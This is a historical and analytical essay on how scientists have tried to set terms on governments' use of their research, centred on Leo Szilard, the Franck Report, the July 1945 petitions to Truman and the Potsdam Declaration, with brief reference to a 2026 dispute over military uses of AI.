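# Scientists' attempts to set terms on how governments use their research

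## Who controls the use of research, and what scientists can ask for

Scientists who develop a technology for a government seldom decide how the government uses it. Some have tried to influence that decision by asking officials to hold back a weapon, proposing rules for its use, or declining to work on it. In the best-known attempt, in July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and dozens of his colleagues petitioned President Harry Truman about the atomic bomb they had helped to build. Similar disputes have followed over other weapons and, by 2026, over military uses of artificial intelligence.

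How much control researchers keep over their work depends a good deal on who pays for it. In early 1939 Szilard wanted to know whether uranium nuclei emit neutrons when they split. If they do, each split can set off others in a chain reaction, which might make a bomb possible. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and did the experiment in one afternoon with the physicist Walter Zinn at Columbia University. Because the money came from a friend, no official had any claim on the result.

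Four years later Szilard was Chief Physicist at the University of Chicago's wartime uranium laboratory, earning $950 a month. His employment contract, preserved among letters from the United States Engineer Office (1944), took effect on 1 May 1943. By accepting it, he acknowledged that the laboratory worked exclusively for the US government, promised to obey federal rules on disclosing information, and agreed to sign over every invention he made on the job. The laboratory could dismiss him at once for "conduct inimical to the interests of the United States Government".

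The government's contracts with laboratories worked in a similar way. The law professor Randal Picker (2014) describes two wartime forms. Under the long form, a laboratory could patent its inventions if the government got a free licence for military purposes. Under the short form, the government decided whether to patent an invention and who controlled the rights. According to the official history of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that ran the bomb programme, a presidential directive to control the project through patents led officials to use the short form in all later contracts and start renegotiating the old ones. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb* that by January 1947 the project's patent office had logged more than 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 secret applications. Part of the purpose was to stop scientists and contractors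 from using ownership to influence atomic policy, a worry that a radio report carried by WVIA (2008) also describes.

Szilard had tried this. He had worked on reactor designs before the government took over the field, and he hoped his patent claims would give him influence over how officials ran the project. General Leslie Groves, its military head, told him to sign over the rights or leave. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Manhattan Project* dates the suspension of his employment to 4 August 1943. Nine days later the Military Policy Committee (1943), the small group that supervised Groves, agreed to offer him about $25,000. Its members thought a long court case might overturn the patents, but they preferred to pay, to protect security and the scientists' morale. In December Szilard sold his application for $15,417.60, but his claims gave him no influence over the project.

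Secrecy takes away most of the influence scientists still have over how their research is used. A researcher on classified work, which outsiders and most colleagues cannot inspect, can't ask the public for support and may not know enough to tell what the government is planning.

### Four kinds of demand

Suppose a state laboratory has built a radar that can detect people through the walls of a house, and the interior minister wants it for the police.

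The engineers could write to the minister and ask her to keep it away from private homes. That is an **appeal**, a request that leaves the decision entirely to those in power. If she throws the letter away, the matter is over, although the engineers can prove later that they asked.

They could demand instead that the police switch the radar on only after a judge has signed a warrant. This is a **condition on use**, a demand that officials meet a stated requirement before they use a technology. The condition isn't binding until the minister accepts it, so in practice scientists often include it in an appeal. Once she accepts it, she has less discretion, because it is clear whether a warrant exists. Officers who use the radar without one break a rule, and a court or a newspaper can catch them if someone outside the police can see the paperwork.

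**Refusal** means withholding one's work, results or collaboration, alone or with others. For example, the two engineers who know how to calibrate a radar could resign without anyone's permission. The minister would then decide whether to carry on without them. If she did, she would have to find two other people who could do the job, which could be very difficult or very easy.

Finally, the engineers might ask for a **moral review**, in which a named person or body must examine whether a use is right before the decision. For instance, an ethics panel would have to consider every new use of the radar before the minister approved it. Unless the panel has a veto, the minister can read its objections, approve the use anyway, and still have fully met the demand. If she never consults the panel, she has broken the procedure, even if the use was defensible.

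Real demands mix these. The petition of July 1945 was an appeal with a condition inside it.

### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took over the American bomb programme in 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project. The physicist Arthur Compton directed the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory (the name was a cover), which studied chain reactions and the production of plutonium, an artificial element that can fuel a bomb. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs, from ordinary uranium. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons.

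Secretary of War Henry Stimson was Groves's superior. In May 1945, with Truman's approval, Stimson set up the Interim Committee to advise on wartime controls, publicity and postwar policy for atomic energy. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014) lists its members, who were nearly all civilians. They included the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant and Truman's representative James Byrnes. Four project leaders, Compton, Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, advised the committee as its Scientific Panel. On 1 June the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Groves, who attended several meetings but was not a member, later wrote that the committee was meant less to provide advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. Groves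 had his own reasons for taking this view, but scientists who hoped to be heard through the committee would have wanted to know that this might be its purpose.

Most of the project's scientists knew little about any of this because of compartmentalization. Under the regulations, described in the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, workers could receive information only if they needed it for their work, and only as much of it as the work required. The rule also applied between sites. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed that Chicago and Los Alamos would exchange only data that helped both laboratories, and nothing about weapons, production reactors or schedules. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

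Oppenheimer won an exception to the compartmentalization policy at Los Alamos. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a weekly colloquium there where scientists could discuss the work as a whole. Groves complained, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting the scientific staff but not the technicians. Others gave up, including the physicist Edward Condon, who left Los Alamos after a month, saying that working under the policy was like doing a very hard job with three hands tied behind your back.

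Szilard told Congress after the war that without the rule, America could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. Under the rule, officials had forbidden the chemist Harold Urey to discuss with him and Fermi whether anyone could produce uranium-235 in quantity. Szilard's figure is a guess that nobody can check, and he had a grievance. The fear of spying was justified, since Soviet agents recruited people at Berkeley and Chicago, and two scientists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed weapon designs to Moscow despite the restrictions.

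The rule's effect on political discussion is easier to see. In the summer of 1945, nobody told the Chicago scientists when the first test would take place. Szilard worked out that the test was close when the Army stopped them from telephoning Los Alamos.

### Szilard's attempts at control before 1945

Szilard was worrying about how a chain reaction might be used before anyone knew how to start one. He had the idea in London in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year. He wanted to keep the patent out of print so that a possible weapon wouldn't spread. In Britain the only way to do that was to assign it to the government, so he gave it to the Admiralty, which ran the navy.

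Szilard also wanted an agreement among the scientists themselves. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes a 1935 letter in which he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with nuclear researchers in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In a note of July 1945, Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell and Winston Churchill's science adviser, recalled Szilard proposing a collective refusal rather than secrecy. The note, which Gene Dannen reproduces in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, has Szilard advocating before the war "some agreement between scientists not to lend themselves" to lethal uses of chain reactions. Cherwell was writing from memory about conversations some years old, in answer to a general who was looking for evidence against Szilard, and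 he admitted that he had never taken the talk very seriously. Szilard may well have proposed both ideas. British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction unworkable (the versions he had in mind then were), disliked secrecy, and suspected that he had taken out the patent for money.

In January 1939 Szilard learned of the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium, which made the question urgent. He asked Fermi, then at Columbia, to keep any work on it secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When pressed, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about ten per cent and called that remote. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if it's the chance that you will die. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the rival group in Paris, that he might soon cable to propose a halt to publication. Two days later Fermi also wrote to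 Joliot but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing. Fermi disliked withholding the result but agreed to go along with the majority, and *Physical Review* delayed the papers. At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt protected their credit, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed to support the plan. Niels Bohr, the most eminent nuclear theorist of the day, went along despite his doubts. Joliot replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, and then said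 that he would publish.

Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the government's official account, attributed Joliot's refusal to withhold publication to a single American letter that had already appeared in *Physical Review*. Weart, who had the cables and the French team's recollections, gives a fuller and more convincing explanation. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues expected a bomb to be many years off, and they needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power. A mistaken press release had led them to think that the Americans were already leaking. The request also came, as far as they could tell, from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia department, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. After Joliot's answer, Columbia published too. In April the French reported that each fission released between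 three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5), and physicists in Britain and Germany went to their governments.

Szilard and his fellow physicists Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt dated 2 August 1939. In the text printed by GHDI, a collection of German historical documents, Einstein wrote that a chain reaction was almost certain in the near future and that powerful bombs were conceivable, though much less certain. Roosevelt received the letter in October and appointed a Uranium Committee, which promised $6,000 for materials and then did very little.

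In February 1940 Szilard tried to put pressure on the government. He wrote a paper arguing that a reactor of graphite and uranium would work, and planned to publish it unless the government asked him not to and agreed to act. Einstein passed the message on, and it reached Roosevelt in March. *How Albert Einstein Helped Blackmail President Roosevelt Over Manhattan Project Funding* quotes Szilard's biographer William Lanouette, who said that one of Einstein's later letters involved "a bit of scientific and political blackmail". The threat was partly a bluff, since Szilard had already asked *Physical Review* not to print the paper until he gave the word. It did get him another committee meeting in late April, but on secrecy the meeting produced only an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

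This time they managed to hold back publications. Szilard talked a graduate student into withholding a thesis. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that in effect pointed the way to plutonium, letting Turner believe that an official policy was coming. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to suppress a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but George Pegram, the head of the Columbia department, sided with Szilard. Then Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, got himself put in charge of a subcommittee of the National Research Council and wrote to the journal editors. They agreed to send him papers on fission before publication, and this voluntary arrangement held. (Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, Weart to around the start of June.)

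Several things had changed in a year. France was falling, and physicists who had thought secrecy improper now felt that they were practically at war. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard never had, and he needed the consent of only a handful of editors rather than every laboratory in four countries. Authors kept their claim to priority even when their papers were withheld. The secrecy may have had large effects. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Weart thinks that publishing the Columbia figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

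The censorship kept results from Germany but did not limit what the American government could do with them. As the government took over the work, its own secrecy began to exclude Szilard. In June 1940 the chairman of the Uranium Committee told a group of scientific advisers, including Szilard and Fermi, that he was dissolving the group because Congress might object to spending large sums on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. That November Szilard joined Columbia's payroll under a $40,000 government contract.

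For most of the war, Szilard pushed for speed. In January 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he urged Vannevar Bush to hurry the bomb along, arguing that unless atomic weapons were used in this war, the public would never grasp how destructive they were and would not make the sacrifices needed for peace. Eighteen months later, he was collecting signatures for the petition to Truman.

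## Use only after terms are public: the petition of July 1945

After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Chicago scientists no longer feared an atomic attack. By July Szilard, who had once wanted to hurry the bomb into use, was asking Truman to hold it back.

Szilard and his co-signers accepted that Truman might eventually use the atomic bomb on Japan, although people often remember their petition as a plea never to use it. They wanted him first to publish the terms Japan would face if it surrendered, and to give it a chance to accept them. Their condition relied on **public terms**, commitments that a government publishes before it acts so that outsiders can check whether it kept them.

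### The Franck Report

Some of the Chicago scientists had already tried a different argument. In the spring, Szilard had gone to South Carolina to warn Byrnes about an arms race with Russia. The Army was furious, and Groves complained that Szilard had given a secret document to a man who didn't know how to handle one. Szilard recalled that Compton calmed the dispute by appointing a committee to consider whether and how to use the bomb. James Franck, a refugee from Germany and Nobel laureate in physics, chaired it. Szilard was one of the other six members, and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the text.

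*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 11 June 1945) expected the American nuclear monopoly to last a few years at most. The committee wrote that British scientists already knew almost everything and that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts by 1940. Buying up the world's uranium wouldn't help, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was bound to have some of its own. The committee thought rivals would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so the shorter estimate was about right.

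The committee also did not expect having more bombs than anyone else to keep the United States safe. A rival that feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and the United States was an easy target because its people and factories were concentrated in a few large cities. Apart from an international agreement with real inspection, the only defence the committee could suggest was to scatter the country's industry and population so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking, a measure its members knew sounded drastic.

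The committee believed that everything depended on an agreement, so it mattered how the world first learned of the bomb. Other countries would hardly trust a nation "capable of secretly preparing and suddenly releasing" such a weapon if that nation then proposed abolishing it. It therefore suggested exploding a bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations, which then meant the wartime alliance.

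Von Hippel and Yoshida point out in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power, ahead of Hiroshima* (2016) that the proposal's intended audience was the Allies and its purpose was arms control after the war. Readers have often taken it as a plan to frighten Japan into surrender. The Interim Committee's Scientific Panel turned the proposal into a question about ending the war. Szilard also blurred its purpose in an article he drafted in 1946, where he described a demonstration that would convince the Japanese of the bomb's power.

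The committee accepted that the United States could bomb Japan after the demonstration if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular area. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, stresses this passage because Compton and other officials described the report as flatly opposed to any use. The committee's condition was harder to meet than the July petition's because it gave other governments a say.

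Most of the reasoning was practical. A surprise attack might wreck any chance of international control. If control was impossible anyway, an early attack looked even worse, because it would start the arms race at once. America would do better to wait until it could make bomb fuel from common uranium and thorium, which would give it a large stockpile in five or six years. Franck and colleagues wrote that this second argument held "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". They were trying to persuade officials who might not care much about Japanese civilians or believe in treaties.

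The committee admitted one weakness in its argument, which was that America could lose its lead by waiting if Congress wouldn't pay for further research without seeing a bomb go off. Another weakness is that the committee underestimated the weapon. It doubted that the first bombs could break Japan's will, partly because they would be small and inefficient, and expected a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years. According to Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki two months later had a yield of about 21,000 tons.

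An Army censor edited the copies in ink. The committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor replaced that phrase with blander wording about military tactics. The censor also blotted out the sentence just after the passage explaining that fear of Germany had driven the scientists to build the bomb so fast.

### The drafts at Chicago and Oak Ridge

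By early July Szilard believed that the Interim Committee would judge the bomb purely on expediency, and mostly on its immediate effects. He no longer expected to change the outcome, but he wanted scientists to put their moral opposition to bombing Japanese cities on record.

The first version of Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 3 July, ends with a request that Truman rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". The body of the text is less absolute. There the signers wrote that the bomb should not be used, "at least not unless" the United States had announced its terms and given Japan an opportunity to surrender. If Japan still refused, they wrote, the United States might have to re-examine its position. In angry language, Szilard called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared American air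 raids on Japan to the German raids on England that Americans had condemned a few years before.

Fifty-nine people signed the petition (Szilard later remembered about 53). By his account they included all the leading physicists at the laboratory and many of the leading biologists, but not the chemists. He went to the chemistry department to ask why, and the chemists told him that the only question was whether dropping the bomb would save more lives than continuing the war without it. This disturbed Szilard and reminded him of Germany around 1933, where he had heard people ask what good it would do to oppose the Nazis and conclude that it would do none.

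The comparison was unfair to the chemists, who were asking about the lives of soldiers and civilians, while the Germans he remembered had been worrying about their own influence. Neither version of the petition answers the chemists' question.

Other colleagues said they would sign something milder, so Szilard rewrote the text. In the version of 17 July, also titled *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), he moved the exception from the body into the request itself. The signers now asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published "the terms which will be imposed upon Japan" in detail and Japan, knowing them, had still refused to surrender. Szilard replaced the passages about ruthlessness and the German raids with a warning about rival powers with atomic bombs and a paragraph on the restraint that America owed the world. He also added a second request, about how Truman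 should decide if Japan refused.

Seventy people at Chicago signed, which Szilard did not consider much of an improvement. But judging by the job titles on Gene Dannen's list of signers, 18 or 19 of them were chemists, nearly as many as were physicists. The exact count depends on how one classifies a man listed as both a junior physicist and a junior chemist. If Szilard remembered the first round correctly, the milder wording won over a good part of the chemistry department, which had turned him down before.

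The signers ranged from Eugene Wigner and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory, to Mildred Ginsberg, who did calculations under the job title "computer". Ten were women. Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson were the only two of the Franck committee's seven members to sign. Franck did not sign, although Szilard recalled that he agreed with the petition and offered to sign if it went through official channels. Published counts of the signers vary because people signed nine separate copies. Szilard usually gave the number as 67.

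Compton claimed that the first petition had demanded that the bomb not be used at all and that other scientists had forced Szilard to back down. Kirstein replies that neither version opposed the bomb unconditionally and that the two did not differ in substance. The texts support his first point, but his second goes too far. A president following either version would have acted the same way until Japan refused to surrender. After that, the July 3 text would have required Truman to reconsider a ban whose reasons all still applied. The signers of the July 17 text accepted in advance that the country might then be "forced to resort to" the bomb, which was a real concession to people who thought using it might be necessary.

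Szilard also sent the first version to Oak Ridge and to Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of circulating it. On 13 July eighteen Oak Ridge scientists endorsed most of the text but replaced its last paragraph with three conditions. Japan must have a chance to surrender on terms that allowed it to develop peacefully, it must receive convincing warnings that a new weapon would be used if it refused, and the Allies must share responsibility for using the bomb. Szilard's petitions never asked for a warning about the weapon.

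A larger group at Oak Ridge signed a text of their own. Gest, who was one of the signers, counted at least 67 names in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, having obtained a copy of the page from the National Archives in 1989. The group wanted the United States to describe and demonstrate the bomb, and let Japan consider the consequences of refusing to surrender, before using it "without restriction". They thought this would make the weapon more effective in the current war and help to prevent later ones. They had taken up the Franck committee's proposal for a demonstration, but wanted Japan to see it. They didn't explain what "without restriction" meant, so the phrase could allow some limited use beforehand.

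Some people at Oak Ridge opposed a delay. The chemist George Parker and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, wrote what they called a "counterpetition", saying they spoke for people with sons and daughters at the front. They accused Szilard of endangering secrecy and predicted that later generations would see the bomb as an ordinary weapon. In a separate letter, Parker opposed any warning and hoped that an impressive victory would help tame the Russians.

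### The argument of 17 July

The signers wrote that until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defence might be "a counterattack by the same means". Germany's defeat had removed that danger, and with it the reason many of them had for building the bomb. That reason had never justified a first strike on a country without atomic bombs. But Truman's reason was to end the war, and the signers granted that atomic attacks might well be effective. The point about Germany therefore explains why the scientists felt released from their earlier support, but it is weaker evidence that Truman was wrong.

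The signers also argued that using the bomb would set a precedent. They wrote that the bombs of 1945 were only a beginning and that there was "almost no limit" to the power of later ones. The first nation to use them for destruction might bear responsibility for "opening the door to an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". This was partly a prediction that others would follow the American example. No state has used an atomic bomb in war since Nagasaki, which counts against the prediction, although the signers could reply that many states have built arsenals. Von Hippel and Yoshida wonder whether the taboo against nuclear weapons would have been as strong if the world had never seen what the bombs did to two cities.

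The argument about precedent also fits awkwardly with the condition. If America published its terms, waited for Japan to refuse and then dropped the bomb, it would still set the precedent of dropping it. The argument was written to support a ban, and it stayed in the petition after the request for a ban was removed. It still gives the condition some support, because using the bomb only against an enemy that had turned down known terms would at least have set a narrower precedent.

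The signers also argued that the strength the United States gained from its lead in atomic power brought "the obligation of restraint". If the country ignored that obligation, they wrote, its moral position would suffer "in the eyes of the world and in our own eyes", and it would be harder to bring the new weapons under control. Szilard told Compton when he handed over the petition that it dealt only with the moral issue. But this argument relies on much the same practical worry as the Franck Report, that the United States could not lead the world to an agreement if nobody trusted it.

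None of these arguments explains why the terms had to be public first. An enemy that hears only a demand for unconditional surrender doesn't know what it is being asked to accept. Destroying a city to force surrender can be a last resort only if the enemy has already rejected an offer it understood. The signers treated this as a minimum condition, writing that such attacks "could not be justified, at least not unless" Japan had known the terms and had a chance to accept them.

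The condition had practical advantages too. Truman could easily meet it without revealing the bomb, because the terms didn't have to mention it, and anyone with a newspaper could see whether he had published them. Szilard's signers could also agree on the condition even though they disagreed about strategy. Some feared that using the bomb would set off an arms race with Russia, and wanted no demonstration until the government had settled its postwar policy. Others wanted an early demonstration, because they thought secrecy would make other countries suspicious. Szilard set out both positions in draft letters to the Secretary of War but kept the dispute out of the petition. The drafts survive in a file with a letter from Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army's district engineer.

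If Japan knew the terms and refused to surrender, the signers asked Truman to decide whether to use the bomb in light of "the considerations presented in this petition" and all the other moral responsibilities involved. Japan's refusal would therefore not settle the question by itself. An outsider could check whether Truman had published the terms, but not whether he had weighed his moral responsibilities, because he would be judging his own decision and would not have to explain it to anyone.

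### Who could form an opinion

Szilard sent out the first version of the petition with a letter dated 4 July, which Dannen has published as *Szilard petition, cover letter* (1945). In it he argued that scientists like the seventy who signed had **standing**, meaning a legitimate claim to a say in a decision, as distinct from the power to affect it.

The public knew nothing of the choice the country faced, and Szilard thought this increased the scientists' responsibility. The people who worked on atomic power were "a sample of the population", he wrote, and "they alone are in a position to form an opinion and declare their stand". Americans blamed ordinary Germans for failing to protest against their government's crimes, even though protest would have endangered the Germans' lives and liberty. The scientists risked only the displeasure of their superiors, so they had less excuse for silence.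 He admitted that the petition was unlikely to change anything, but asked colleagues to sign anyway.

He may have understated the risk. The Army later drew up lists of the Chicago signers and marked each person "important" or "not important". Dannen infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, but Kirstein found no evidence of a purge. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), few signers kept working on weapons after the war. Many could not get security clearance, and others still had moral objections.

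Szilard was right that secrecy had shut out the public. Citizens can't object to a weapon they have never heard of, so unless insiders speak up, officials hear no objection from ordinary people. The Franck committee had made a more modest version of the claim, describing its members as a few citizens who happened to know of a grave danger.

"They alone" went too far, though. The scientists knew about the bomb, but secrecy kept them from knowing much about the war. When Szilard wrote his letter, officials in Washington were already drafting a public call for Japan to surrender. The United States was reading Japan's diplomatic cables, and the Soviet Union had secretly promised to join the war. Some of these facts helped the petitioners' case and others hurt it, but the scientists could not take any of them into account. The signers were also volunteers, and so a poor sample even of scientists.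 A poll at Chicago that month found opinion there divided.

### The Potsdam Declaration

On 26 July, nine days after the date on the final petition, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. Truman had not seen the petition, so the declaration wasn't a reply to it. But he and his allies had published terms before using the bomb, so their actions can be compared with what the scientists had asked.

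Truman had already outlined surrender terms. In a statement of 8 May (Truman Library, 1945), he said that unconditional surrender would end the influence of Japan's military leaders and let its soldiers return to their families and jobs, and that it would not mean exterminating or enslaving the Japanese people. The petition's signers wanted terms "in detail", and the *Proclamation by the Heads of Governments* (State Department, 1945) gave much more detail than his statement.

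| What the signers asked | What the Allies did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the terms for Japan | Issued thirteen clauses on 26 July, under the words "Following are our terms" | Yes |
| Publish them in detail | Set out Japan's borders, disarmament, an occupation and trials for war crimes; left open the length of the occupation and the size of reparations; omitted the Emperor | Partly |
| Assure the Japanese of a peaceful life at home | Promised that disarmed soldiers could return to "peaceful and productive lives", and that Japan could keep civilian industry and later resume trade | Yes |
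| Wait until Japan, knowing the terms, refused | Waited eleven days; the prime minister said publicly that Japan would ignore the declaration | Mostly |
| Decide afresh after a refusal, weighing the moral responsibilities | Issued the order to bomb on 25 July | No |

Truman's statement in May had already included the idea of a peaceful life, so the close match between the petition and the declaration on this point need not mean that one copied the other. The Truman Library Institute describes the declaration as giving Japan a way out of the war.

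The serious gap in the terms was the Emperor's status. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Tokyo, had told Truman in June that leaving the Emperor's status unclear would prolong the war. On 29 June John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, reported that the people who seemed to know Japan best thought it was unlikely to accept a declaration without a promise about the Emperor. The draft that reached Truman contained such a promise, but it was removed after Byrnes, by then secretary of state, opposed it.

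At Potsdam on 24 July, Stimson tried to save some assurance to Japan that the dynasty would continue. Truman told him that they could convey it later through diplomatic channels, so he was willing to consider offering Japan a term that he would not publish. Szilard's condition should have ruled this out, because he had asked America to publish the terms it "will" impose. After the surrender, the Allies did leave Hirohito on the throne.

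Historians disagree about whether Japan would have accepted if the promise had stayed in. Burr quotes Herbert Bix's view that it probably would not have. Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that Truman expected Japan to refuse without the promise and needed that refusal to justify the bomb. An intercepted cable of late July supports Bix's view. Naotake Sato, Japan's ambassador in Moscow, had urged his government to accept unconditional surrender if it could keep the imperial house, and the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, rejected the advice. (Togo may not have felt free to sound conciliatory in an official cable.) But the petition's condition was that Japan know the terms it was refusing, whether or not it would have accepted them, and Japan did not know the terms on the matter its leaders cared about most.

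The Allies also left out the bomb. They threatened "prompt and utter destruction", and the Nuclear Museum's *Proclamation Defining Terms for Japanese Surrender* (1945) notes a theory that this referred to the atomic bomb. Nobody in Tokyo could have worked that out from the wording, because Truman had threatened "utter destruction" of Japan's war industry in May and American bombers had been burning Japanese cities for months. The declaration failed by the standard of the eighteen at Oak Ridge, who wanted convincing warnings of a new weapon, but not by that of the Chicago petition, because Szilard had never asked for such a warning.

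It is debatable whether Japan refused the declaration. When journalists asked about it, Prime Minister Suzuki apparently said that the government could only ignore it and would fight to the bitter end. The verb he used, *mokusatsu*, means roughly to kill with silence. But Togo cabled Sato that the government was adopting "a policy of careful study", and he still hoped that Moscow would mediate. American codebreakers included that cable in their summary of 29 July, so Washington had both answers within three days. When Moscow later declared war on Japan, it called the response a refusal.

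A government that publicly says it will ignore an offer has, for most purposes, refused it, and nothing suggests that Tokyo was about to accept. On 2 August Togo was still telling Sato how difficult it was to agree on peace terms at home. Even after Hiroshima he couldn't persuade the cabinet to surrender on the basis of the declaration. The argument that Japan had not refused depends heavily on a private cable.

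Taken literally, the request for public terms came close to being met. The Allies published real terms, and Japan knew them and rejected them before the bomb was dropped. The large exception was the Emperor, whose future the terms left unstated. But the Allies did this without changing their plans. A staff paper of 29 June, probably by General George Lincoln, had recommended issuing the declaration just before the bombardment of Japan reached its peak. Stimson, or someone in his office, wrote "S1", a code name for the bomb, beside that sentence. These officials saw the offer and the attack as parts of one campaign, whereas the scientists had seen the offer as a barrier to be cleared before the bomb could be used. In practice, the scientists' condition was loose enough to allow either approach.

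On 25 July, the day before the Potsdam Declaration, General Thomas Handy signed a directive to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki. This did not breach the petition's request about terms, which covered only the use of the bomb, not preparations for using it. Truman could still have called off the attack if Japan had accepted. But the order made bombing the default, so the attack could go ahead without anyone deciding that Japan had refused or asking what its refusal justified.

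The signers had wanted Truman to make that decision, but the order did not require him to. It also directed the Air Force to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. A crew dropped the second bomb on Nagasaki under the same order, three days after the bombing of Hiroshima.

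## The view that elected government alone decides

Some physicists who knew as much about the bomb as Szilard thought he had no business telling Truman how to use it. They believed scientists could build the weapon and explain what it would do, but the decision about its use belonged to the government and, through it, to the voters. In 2026, officials and defence contractors made much the same argument against an AI company that tried to limit military uses of its products.

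This view has much in its favor. Americans could vote Truman out in 1948 if he decided badly, but they could not remove Szilard. Many of them had sons who might have to invade Japan, and they might have been appalled to learn that seventy people at a Chicago laboratory had petitioned to set conditions on a weapon that could bring those sons home. People who wish the petition had worked might not want a rule giving scientists power over presidents, because it would have given the same power to the Oak Ridge chemists who opposed delay and to Teller, who later campaigned for the hydrogen bomb.

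The argument has three premises:

- Technical skill is not political judgement. A chemist who can purify plutonium doesn't thereby know when Japan's cabinet will give up.
- People who order the use of force must answer to the public for it. Officials do, at least eventually, and scientists don't.
- Work belongs to whoever paid for it. Taxpayers bought the bomb, so their government may decide how to use it.

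If these premises are true, scientists should not have a veto over what a government does with their work. The premises give much less support to the idea that scientists should keep their opinions to themselves, or that they should carry on working whatever they think, though people who hold this view often draw those conclusions too.

### Skill and judgement

On 16 June 1945 the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel answered a request for its views on the first use of the bomb. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that "as scientific men" they had "no proprietary rights" over the general uses of atomic energy. They said they were among the few citizens who had been able to think about these problems for years, but they made "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military ones.

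Just above this disclaimer, they had recommended using the bomb. They could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and asking how the countries could all cooperate to improve international relations.

Disclaiming authority while giving advice isn't necessarily inconsistent. The committee had asked the four physicists for their views, and answering a question is different from claiming a right to decide. Whether a demonstration would work was also partly a technical matter, but it depended on how Japan's leaders would react, and the physicists had no special knowledge of that. Calling the alternatives unacceptable required a moral judgement, which their training hadn't prepared them to make either.

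Officials chose the panel's four members, all project leaders, so it was not a neutral sample of scientists. The members admitted that their colleagues disagreed, then sided with those who favoured military use. In the July poll at Chicago, according to Gest, 46 per cent wanted a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. Only 15 per cent wanted to use it in the most militarily effective way. The poll covered one laboratory, and a "military demonstration" could mean several things, but the panel's recommendation was closer to the smaller group's view. The War Department nevertheless treated the panel as speaking for the scientists. A government that listens only to its own panel is still taking political advice from scientists it selected in advance.

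Oppenheimer, who signed the paper for the panel, gave Teller stricter advice. Teller (1983), in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, recalled asking him about circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer replied that scientists had no right to use their prestige to influence political decisions, and that the leaders in Washington were wise people who understood Japanese psychology. Teller remembered feeling relieved that he didn't have to do anything. Years later he learned that Oppenheimer had been advising those leaders, and complained that Oppenheimer had denied the less influential Szilard any right to an opinion.

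Teller also claimed that only Oppenheimer had really wanted immediate use of the bomb. He said Compton and Lawrence had favoured a demonstration but knew too little about the bomb's mechanics to argue for one. This claim needs caution, because Teller wasn't on the panel and had testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing in 1954. The complaint about double standards is easier to accept because the panel's paper survives.

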